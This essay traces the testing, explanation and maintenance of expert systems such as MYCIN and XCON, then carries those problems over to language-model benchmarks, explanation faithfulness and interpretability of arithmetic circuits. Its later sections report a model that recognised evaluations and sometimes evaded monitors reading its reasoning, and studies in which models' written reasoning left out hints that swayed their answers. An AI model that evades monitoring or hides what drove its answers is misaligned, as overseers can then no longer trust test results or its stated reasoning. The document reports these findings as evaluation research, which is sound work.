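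Linear models work well under three conditions. Raising any one input must always shift the expected outcome in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. The inputs must be measured with some error, and so must the outcome. Grades fit this description. A blood count that is dangerous when too high or too low does not, unless someone rescales it first. R1's task was even further from meeting these conditions, because its output was a layout of circuit boards rather than a score.

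Rushby suggested two uses for these formulas. One was as a minimum standard, since a rule base that took years to write should clearly beat a formula that somebody could fit in an afternoon. Neither MYCIN's evaluation nor R1's acceptance test included such a comparison. The second use was to save experts' time. If a program and a formula gave similar answers in 850 of 1,000 cases, the experts could concentrate on the other 150 and check a small sample of the 850. However, the program and the formula may make the same mistake, which the experts could catch only in the sample.

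### How scoring can flatter a program

When one answer is common, a program can agree with an expert in a high percentage of cases by chance. If both diagnosed bacterial infection in 80% of cases, but chose those cases at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The kappa statistic, which Preece describes, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the program agrees with the expert in 80% of these cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

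Another recommended method had a more serious weakness. Robert O'Keefe, whose work both Rushby and Preece draw on, proposed comparing the program's result with the expert's in each case and calculating a confidence interval for the average difference. The developers could accept the program if the interval included zero.

This rule gives developers an incentive to run small tests, because a program that is worse than the experts is more likely to pass with fewer cases. For example, a program might score 5 points below the experts on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between cases. With ten cases, the 95% interval runs from about −16 to +6, which includes zero, so the program passes. With 100 cases and the same average, the interval runs from about −8 to −2, and the program fails. A sounder rule would set in advance the largest shortfall that users could tolerate and require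 the whole interval to lie above that limit.

### Small changes and many paths

Because experts' verdicts were expensive, Rushby recommended using sensitivity analysis to learn more from each test case. The tester makes small changes to the facts of a case, or to the numbers in the rules, and looks for large changes in the output. MYCIN's developers did this with their certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference, so experts may have spent more effort than necessary deciding whether a piece of evidence deserved 0.4 or 0.7.

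Problems could still arise near MYCIN's threshold, since a condition's certainty factor had to exceed 0.2 for the condition to count as true. If a rule with a certainty factor of 0.8 has a premise at 0.25, its conclusion gets 0.20 and cannot satisfy a later rule, but raising the premise to 0.26 gives the conclusion 0.208, which is enough. Such a sudden change may be correct, since two patients with similar symptoms may have different diseases, but developers can use it to decide where to look for faults.

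Sensitivity analysis tests small variations on cases the testers already have, so it may leave most of a rule base untested. Programmers test conventional software partly by following paths through the code. In a rule base, a path is a chain of rules from the facts of a case to a conclusion. Preece gives an estimate of about 900 paths for MYCIN, based on an average of 5.5 branches at each of four levels (5.5⁴ ≈ 915). A single consultation follows several paths, so the number of possible combinations is larger still. Ten meningitis cases could test only a small fraction of those combinations.

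The number of paths also grows much faster than the number of rules. In an analysis of parts of ONCOCIN's rule base, going from 4 rules to 29 raised the lower bound on the number of paths from 30 to 8,163. On average, each additional rule raised the bound by about a quarter. An oncologist who spent ten minutes on one test case for each path through the 29 rules would need over 1,300 hours.

Testing each path once would still miss many wrong numbers. One method Preece describes therefore tests each condition at five values: the stated value, just above and below it, and far above and below it. But a rule with three such conditions needs 125 tests (5³), and Preece found no evidence that anyone had used the method on a working system.

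ScriptGen, ONCOCIN's test generator, cut the number of tests by grouping cases that should have the same answer. Writing cases by hand was very tedious because a single case could involve 20 measurements at each of ten clinic visits, or 200 values. The tester chose what to test, and ScriptGen produced different patient histories that should all lead to the same recommendation. If histories with values near a limit gave different recommendations, a number in a rule was probably slightly wrong. If histories with random values gave different recommendations, a rule was probably missing or badly mistaken.

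To do this, ScriptGen needed medical knowledge. Preece says this should come from different experts, because a generator built on ONCOCIN's rules would have the same gaps as ONCOCIN. In a trial, a specialist suggested likely errors, the researchers planted ten of them, and ScriptGen's cases exposed five. The method was best at revealing inconsistency. If an error changed the advice in the same way for every patient in a group, someone still had to notice that the advice was wrong.

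### What developers did in practice

*Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, reports a survey of expert system projects at NASA, other government agencies and companies. Under half of the projects had any documented requirements. Over 60% had trouble judging how much of the system their tests covered, and follow-up interviews showed that many developers did not know the existing techniques for doing so. Many developers were subject specialists with little programming experience. The finished systems were generally less accurate or reliable than people had expected, although it is unclear from the survey whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high.

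IBM and NASA responded with a four-day course and then worked directly with a few projects. One was a program that helped flight controllers spot failures in the Space Shuttle's electrical systems. In that group, the same person was usually the expert, the developer and the user, and people regarded written requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". The developers had about ten special test cases and considered testing finished when the program passed them all.

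French and colleagues helped the group write requirements following Rushby's approach and planned a statistical test that would include at least one failure of every electrical circuit the program monitored. After six to eight months, the group had draft documents but had not started formal testing. It did not seem to be keeping up the new methods, which nobody had the authority to require. Rushby quotes two other writers who called this a vicious circle, in which nobody demanded proper testing of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because nobody demanded it.

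### The same problems with language models

Developers now test language models far more heavily than anyone tested MYCIN, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded problems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from real software projects. A model changes the code, and tests determine whether the change works. OpenAI had software developers screen the problems in 2024 to remove unfair ones. But in February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

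The MYCIN judges also rejected much competent work, but they could mark a treatment as an acceptable alternative to their own. An automatic test accepts only the answers its author anticipated. As models improve, faulty tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures, so a benchmark is least reliable for comparing the best models.

Exposure to test problems is harder to detect in a language model than it was in a rule base. If R1's developers had written a rule to fit one test order, someone reading the rules could have found it. If a test problem was in a language model's training data, the model may reproduce the solution, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether it recalled the solution or worked it out.

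Benchmarks also favour problems that are easy to mark, which is why Epoch AI tested models on its own office work. DEC's test orders were convenient in a similar way, but the company could easily have drawn a better sample at random from a year's orders. The developers of a general model can sample past conversations, but these may not resemble future ones because people keep finding new uses for the model.

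Models that recognise a test pose a problem that expert systems never did. In November 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes passages reporting that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model recognises the test, though recognising it does not prove that the model behaves differently. This also weakens the evidence available to regulators who rely on test results.

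The MYCIN study hid the prescribers' identities from the judges, who might have been prejudiced against a computer. Testers of language models may also have to disguise the test itself, because a model might respond differently if its input shows signs of a test. MYCIN's testers didn't need to do this because the program applied the same rules to test cases and patients. Anyone who doubted this could have searched the rule base for a condition that distinguished between them.

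## Did readable rules make large systems understandable?

Anyone with a text editor could search MYCIN's rules for one suspicious condition in a few seconds. Working out what hundreds or thousands of rules would do together was much harder. Two groups found this independently. Stanford researchers who tried to teach medicine with MYCIN's rules discovered that the rules left out most of what a student wanted to know. Engineers at DEC found that R1, by then called XCON, became steadily harder to change, although anyone who knew its language could still read each rule.

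### What WHY and HOW could answer

MYCIN's WHY command traced the question on the screen up to the goals behind it, and its HOW command traced a conclusion down to its grounds. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician asks how MYCIN knew that an organism was facultative, meaning that it grows with or without oxygen. MYCIN answered that RULE027 had supported this with strength 0.8 and had given 0.2 to the alternative that it was anaerobic. When the physician asked how it knew the gram stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

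The engine took these answers from the history tree, a record it built as it ran. For each goal, the tree recorded whether the engine had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and which condition had made each of the others fail. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had not done something. If a user asked whether it had considered steroids, it could reply that RULE543 would have used that fact, but that another rule had already excluded steroids based on the user's answer to question 23.

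The explanations were faithful to the computation, but their accuracy depended partly on the programmers' understanding of how the engine worked. Programmers had written a separate routine for each type of question, and these routines did not read the engine's code. If somebody had changed the engine without updating the routines, an explanation could have been wrong about the order of events, though it would still have printed the actual rules.

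MYCIN's WHY command explained less than its name suggests. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford, 2018) separates a request for a trace of a system's working ("How?") from a request for its rationale ("Why?"). By that definition, MYCIN's HOW and WHY commands both answered "How?" questions. WHY meant roughly "which rule needs this fact, and what does that rule conclude?" Davis, who wrote the explanation routines, pointed out at the time that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer "why" in any other sense.

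### What the rules left out

William Clancey ran into this limit when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule that a patient under eight should not get tetracycline. A student who asked why could only get the rule back. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, because a dangerous infection may matter more than the colour of a child's teeth, but nobody could work that out from the rule itself.

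Other rules had similar gaps. Wallis and Shortliffe mention one that paired the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, an antibiotic from another family, but omitted the fact that the two work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly didn't normally reason through those steps. The experts had not been careless, since the chemistry of tetracycline is the same for every child and a working doctor doesn't need to think about it.

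Clancey's other finding concerned the order of the conditions. RULE535, the "alcoholic rule", has five:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but it also acted as a set of instructions, because the engine tried to settle each condition before going on to the next. Conditions 1 and 3 made MYCIN follow a diagnostic strategy from the general to the specific, establishing that the patient had meningitis, and then that it was bacterial, before considering particular bacteria. Condition 4 was there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a toddler drank alcohol, which worked only because it came before condition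 5.

Some of the other orderings had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules bearing on a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had typed them in. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 came before rule 543. A reader of the rule base could not tell which orderings reflected medical judgement and which were accidental.

The meanings of words also changed over time. "Significant" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The advice was still correct, so there were no errors to draw attention to the change.

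Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy and the classification of diseases separately from the medical rules. A general instruction to pursue unusual causes after common ones could then apply to any disease. The conversion took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules, because the rules' purposes could not be recovered from the text. This consultation was necessary even though MYCIN was small by later standards and could translate its rules into English, and it was possible only because the people who wrote the rules were still around to ask.

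Clancey wrote the missing causes into a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and produces symptoms. The alcoholic rule became a statement that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. But he doubted that a program should diagnose this way, because doctors can't observe most of those steps and have to assume them. An expert goes more or less directly from evidence to likely causes, then uses the causal story to check that everything fits.

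Ten years later, Clancey claimed less for such justifications. In the 1970s the group had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, calls them design rationales written after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

### Keeping the reasons as the program is written

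At MIT, William Swartout tried to prevent the reasons behind a program's decisions from being lost. He started with a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. It could translate its own code into English, so it could report that it lowered the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high. But only the people who had written the program knew why it did so.

Swartout's XPLAIN, described in 1983, generated part of the digitalis program from written medical facts and principles for giving drugs. The facts included that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to fire on its own, and that too much of this can lead to a fatal disturbance of rhythm. One principle was that the program should check for any finding that makes a drug's dangerous effect worse, and lower the dose if that finding is present. XPLAIN searched the facts for every finding that fitted the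 principle, such as high calcium or low potassium, wrote the code for each, and recorded which facts and principle it had used. When a user asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN produced its answer from that record.

XPLAIN's explanations gave reasons and matched the program, because XPLAIN had derived the program from those reasons. This also helped with maintenance, since correcting one principle corrected all the code derived from it. But somebody had to write down the physiology and the principles in enough detail to generate a working program. This was feasible for digitalis. Many of MYCIN's rules, however, recorded complications that Clancey could not easily express as physiological processes, and some associations in medicine have no known mechanism.

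### How XCON grew

XCON is the best-documented case of a rule base that people had to maintain for years. McDermott gives the number of rules up to the end of 1980. *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, covers the next few years, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last figure.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration |
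| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for DEC's acceptance test |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's staff take over maintenance |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handles all VAX-11 models made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |

The demonstration version could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott was surprised that handling special situations then took twice as many rules as the basic task.

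The fall from 750 rules to 500 shows how untidy the rules had become within a year. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting the system in a newer version of its language. They dropped about 100 rules that tested needlessly whether a goal had been reached, and another 50 that the new language made unnecessary. They removed 150 more by merging duplicates and replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and added 50 new rules. McDermott concluded that a rule base that grows piece by piece is likely to become "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. He expected XCON to need more than one such rewrite.

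Piecemeal growth was also a strength of rules. When a factory asked for configurations adapted to one customer's needs, the team added about 100 rules and changed almost none of the existing ones. Such additions are quick because nobody has to reorganise the existing rules, but without that reorganisation the structure gets a little worse each time.

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year, which is some 3,100 rules, or 60 a week. Much of this was unavoidable, since DEC kept bringing out new products that XCON had to cover. Soloway and colleagues describe its performance as satisfactory, but the system had become harder to change.

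Although XCON was written as separate if-then rules, the experts on computer assembly could not maintain it by themselves. DEC's first support group had 12 people, five of whom maintained the program itself. Each needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. Polit considers maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system and describes DEC's later training for it, a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. According to the figure from Haigh quoted earlier, 59 technical staff were doing this work by 1989.

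### What RIME changed

DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language whose name stands for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". XCON's original language ran whichever matching rule was the most specific, so developers learned to make one rule run before another by adding an extra condition to the first. Someone who read that rule later would see a condition about, say, a cable, and could not know that it was there only to influence the order in which rules ran.

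In RIME, developers divided the work into areas and declared each rule's role within its area. Some rules proposed next steps. Others rejected poor proposals, chose among the rest, carried out the choice, or checked whether the goal had been reached. A rule that rejected a bad position for a circuit board was labelled as a rejection rule, so a maintainer asking why XCON had avoided that position knew where to look.

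DEC's approach in RIME was close to Clancey's in NEOMYCIN, though Clancey wanted to teach students and DEC wanted to keep its factories running. Both projects took knowledge about the order of steps out of the individual rules and put it where people could read it. RIME recorded each rule's purpose in the program but not why the rule was true of the hardware, so an engineer still had to ask somebody who knew.

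### The human window

Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh, thought the trouble would get worse when machines began to write the rules. He called the range of programs that people can follow the "human window". In chess, for example, one program might store the best move for every position in an endgame, which takes an enormous table and almost no calculation. Another might store very little and search millions of continuations. A person can remember a moderate number of patterns and look a few moves ahead, so neither program is much use as an explanation, even if it never makes a mistake.

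Michie's colleagues found that chess players could not follow the endgame decision trees that ID3 produced. Alen Shapiro partly solved this by having a chess expert break the endgame problem into smaller questions that a player would recognise, such as whether a particular threat existed, and letting the program learn a small tree for each. Players could follow the result, but the method needed an expert to supply the concepts, which brought back some of the labour that learning from examples was supposed to save.

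With other endgames, nobody found the concepts. In the 1980s a computer database showed that two bishops generally beat a knight, in a type of position that players had long considered a draw. John Roycroft, a leading authority on endgames, studied this endgame at length with the database and still could not play it reliably.

Michie considered this a social danger. He and Danny Kopec wrote a report for the European Commission in 1983 on the mismatch between machine representations and human concepts. One of its cases was an automated steel mill in the Netherlands, where operators who did not understand what the control program was doing became unsure when to intervene. Michie worried that the same thing could happen in air traffic control and nuclear power. He thought designers should keep such programs inside the human window even if the programs performed somewhat worse.

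In 1988 he also proposed a test for it. He reserved his highest grade of machine learning for programs that could teach people what they had learned, so that a person did better at the task after studying the program's rules than after studying the data alone. Meeting this standard is much harder than printing the rules in English, and GUIDON's difficulties suggest that MYCIN's rules would not have done very well on it.

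### Are long lists of rules any clearer than networks?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, first published in 2016, Zachary Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Many researchers at the time assumed that rules and decision trees were interpretable and neural networks were not. In one sense, Lipton argued, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time, and that depends more on the model's size than its type.

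XCON fits his description. McDermott put a typical order at about 1,000 steps. At one minute per step, which is fast when thousands of rules might apply, a person would need nearly 17 hours to work through a single order.

Lipton also recognised a weaker kind of transparency, in which each part of a model has an intelligible meaning on its own. Large rule bases keep this advantage over language models. When an assembly plant reported a bad configuration, DEC's staff could usually tell, without understanding XCON as a whole, whether the cause was an incorrect rule, a missing rule, a wrong component description, faulty input or a mistake by the person complaining. Nobody can trace a language model's mistake to one of its weights and correct it in this way.

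Seeing a system's parts may not improve people's judgement, however. In experiments reported by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, thousands of people used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. People who saw a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

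### Explanations from language models

A current language model, asked why young children should not have tetracycline, will mention the effect on their teeth and can discuss when a doctor might prescribe the drug anyway. MYCIN lacked this knowledge, but its explanations were guaranteed to describe how it reached its answers. A language model produces its explanation by the same process of predicting words that produced the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer.

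In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the total, while another determined that it must end in 5. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. Clancey's physicians may sometimes have done something similar when pressed for the reasons behind their rules.

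Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. There is more reason to expect this text to be faithful, because it is already part of the model's input when the model produces its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

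Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault in 2025 without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers counted this sort of rationalisation in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very unreliable in the test with planted hints and almost perfect in this one because the tests measure different things. A model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out what influenced its answer.

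The evaluation group METR helped explain the difference later that year. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything down, because there is nothing to work out. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to reason through them, the written reasoning almost always showed the model doing so. Written reasoning seems most trustworthy on tasks that the model could not do without it.

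In Epoch AI's 2026 research test, the working notes of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were a better guide to what the models had done than their final write-ups. But GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests, which suggests that a measurement made on one model may not hold for its successor. Anyone who must supply reasons that a court or regulator can review would need to repeat the measurement for each new version.

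## In what sense does a neural network contain rules?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its answer matched the school method of addition, but it computed that answer differently. Similarly, a falling stone behaves as Newton's laws describe without calculating anything. MYCIN's rules described both its behaviour and its computation, because its engine took a rule such as RULE036 from a list and applied it. With a neural network, an engineer has to ask separately whether a rule predicts the outputs and whether the network computes them by anything like that rule.

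Whether a network's weights carry out a rule matters most for cases nobody has tested. If they do, there is some reason to expect the network to follow the rule in those cases too. If the network merely behaves as the rule describes on the test cases, it may stop doing so on others.

### The past tense of English verbs

Psychologists and linguists argued over this distinction in the 1980s. Children who have been saying "came" and "went" often start saying "comed" and "goed", as though they had discovered the rule "add -ed". In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network that made similar mistakes without being given the rule. Its 460 input units represented fragments of a verb's sound, its 460 output units represented fragments of the past tense, and a weight connected each input to each output. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added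 410 others, most of them regular. The network then began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the rule might only describe what speakers do.

In a long 1988 rebuttal, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the mistakes appeared when the researchers abruptly changed the training verbs, which does not happen to children. The network also received only sounds, so it could not give different past tenses to "ring" and "wring". For some unfamiliar verbs it produced nonsense, such as "membled" instead of "mailed". Anyone who uses the rule "add -ed" can apply it to a verb that resembles no other, whereas this network depended on resemblance.

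The 1986 network is long obsolete, and *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) found that newer networks escape most of the criticisms. These networks read a verb's sounds in order and write out the past tense step by step. The tests used real verbs withheld from training, according to *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022). The result answers the complaint that networks perform badly, but a count of correct answers cannot establish whether the newer networks compute by a rule.

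### Reading rules from single units

In a small network, it can be possible to tell from the weights whether a unit follows a rule. Suppose a unit has three inputs that are either on or off, each with a weight of 2, and becomes active when the total exceeds 3. One input gives 2, two give 4 and three give 6, so the unit follows the rule "at least two of the three" for all eight combinations of inputs.

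A unit that needs any two of three equally weighted inputs takes three ordinary if-then rules, one for each pair. A unit that needs any ten of twenty takes 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing ten inputs from twenty. The same unit takes one line in M-of-N form ("at least ten of these twenty inputs"). How comprehensible a unit looks therefore depends partly on the notation.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) used this form to correct written rules. Towell and Shavlik copied textbook rules about DNA into a network by giving large weights to the connections that the rules required, trained the network on examples, and turned it back into rules. To extract the rules, their program grouped each unit's connections by weight and replaced each weight with its group's average. It then discarded groups that never affected the result, readjusted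 the thresholds and wrote out what remained.

In one worked example, a unit has three connections of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. The threshold lies between these totals, so the weak inputs never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule is "at least two of the three strong inputs".

One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene. From a trained network of about 3,000 connections, the program produced nine rules. An older method that produced only plain if-then rules needed 322 and was less accurate. The nine rules also left out the textbook's conditions about the twist of the DNA molecule, which the network had learned not to use.

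The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that each unit keeps the meaning it had in the original rules. These assumptions are reasonable for a network built from rules, but nobody assigns meanings to the units in a language model.

### Fitting a tree to the whole network

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that avoids both assumptions by not using the network's weights. It builds a decision tree that imitates the network's answers. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because every question divides the cases again. TREPAN generates more cases that fit the answers so far and labels them by running them through the network. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing the next question, which may be in M-of-N form.

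TREPAN decides where to add a question by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those cases where the tree's answer differs from the network's. It would split a branch that receives 10% of cases and differs from the network on half of them, which scores 0.05, before a branch that receives 40% of cases and differs on 10% of them, which scores 0.04.

Craven and Shavlik judged the trees on accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of test cases that a tree classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the network. They had no direct measure of comprehensibility, so they counted the questions and symbols in each tree. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a successor to ID3 that learned from the data alone.

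| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree (TREPAN / C4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

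TREPAN's trees were smaller than C4.5's and more accurate on every task. But a tree can be nearly as accurate as a network without making the same mistakes. On promoters, the network was wrong in 9.4% of cases and the tree in 12.4%, and they disagreed in 14.3%. Since there are only two possible answers, both must have been wrong in about 3.8% of cases. The tree therefore reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation for heart disease gives about 90%.

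Towell and Shavlik measured this directly on another DNA task. Their rules matched the network on 95% of the training examples it got right, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. Overall fidelity was still 93% because the network was seldom wrong. Anyone using the rules to find the network's errors would have missed most of them.

On new examples from that task, the extracted rules did slightly better than the network, probably because the conversion had discarded accidental patterns. This helps if the rules will replace the network, but they make the network look better than it is if it stays in use.

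Keeping a tree small enough to understand can also make it less faithful to the network. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions, and they note that some networks might need very large trees to match them closely.

### The asthma rule

A readable rule can expose a fault in a neural network even if nobody extracted the rule from that network. In the mid-1990s, a health-care project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks did best. On one set of records, a network gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each finding.

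Another program learned if-then rules from the records, much as AQ11 had done for soybean diseases. One of its rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. If a hospital had relied on a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit, it could have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

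The researchers were sure that the network, too, had learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't know what similar patterns the network contained. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. So they chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the asthma weight was visible and anyone could change its sign.

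The rule learner had revealed only part of the problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk on this work, suggests that the network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered risk. Nobody noticed this in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

Caruana and colleagues found these patterns when they fitted another kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. For each finding, this model has a curve that shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk. It adds up the curves and a few terms for pairs of findings. A doctor can redraw any curve that looks wrong. The model ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The old network had beaten logistic regression by about two points on these records, so the readable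 model nearly matched it.

Correcting the asthma curve would probably lower the model's score on the old records, because the asthmatic patients in them did survive more often. Testing on such records would therefore make the correction look like a mistake. Recognizing that the curve needed correcting required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

### Readable models from the start

Cases like this support Rudin's (2018) argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models from the beginning, rather than train an opaque model and then build a second model to explain it. Imperfect fidelity is central to this argument, because an explanation that agreed with the network in every case could replace it. If an explanation agrees in only 90% of cases, it misdescribes the network in the other 10%, and the person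 affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, states a strict version of the proposal, in which nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without first proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. According to the survey, opaque models would probably rarely meet this standard.

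The argument is strong for tasks like the pneumonia one, in which somebody had already reduced each patient to 46 named findings. It is harder to apply to open-ended language tasks, because nobody has built a readable model that can debug a program or answer whatever question a physician types in. Cyc's history suggests that people have tried, though their failure does not prove that such a model is impossible.

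This reply does not cover every use of a language model, because people often use general models for narrow decisions. A hospital could use a language model to pick out the 46 findings from a doctor's notes, then use a readable model to estimate the risk. Staff could check each finding against the notes.

### What networks compute when they add

When researchers cannot use a readable model, they have to look inside the network. Arithmetic is a convenient subject because the right answers and several ways of reaching them are known.

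In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. Transformers are the type of network used in language models. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right while failing on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

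The researchers worked out from the weights that the network had learned a rule nobody had written. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the two angles using trigonometric identities. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where the frequency *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. This is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The network adds the results for five frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbours. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

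Another network may reach the same answers by a different rule. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock. Some added angles. Others found the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and used its direction to identify the sum. The midpoint method fails when the numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The finished networks' answers alone would have given little reason to suspect that they worked differently.

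General-purpose language models at first looked much less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four, including two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic. Of these neurons, 91% matched some simple pattern. One responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether a number is even. The contributions of many neurons, none of which determines the answer alone, add up to give 158 the highest total.

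Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The mechanism resembles a very large M-of-N rule with unequal weights. People can describe most of the parts, although the researchers had to define the categories and may have imposed human ideas on the model.

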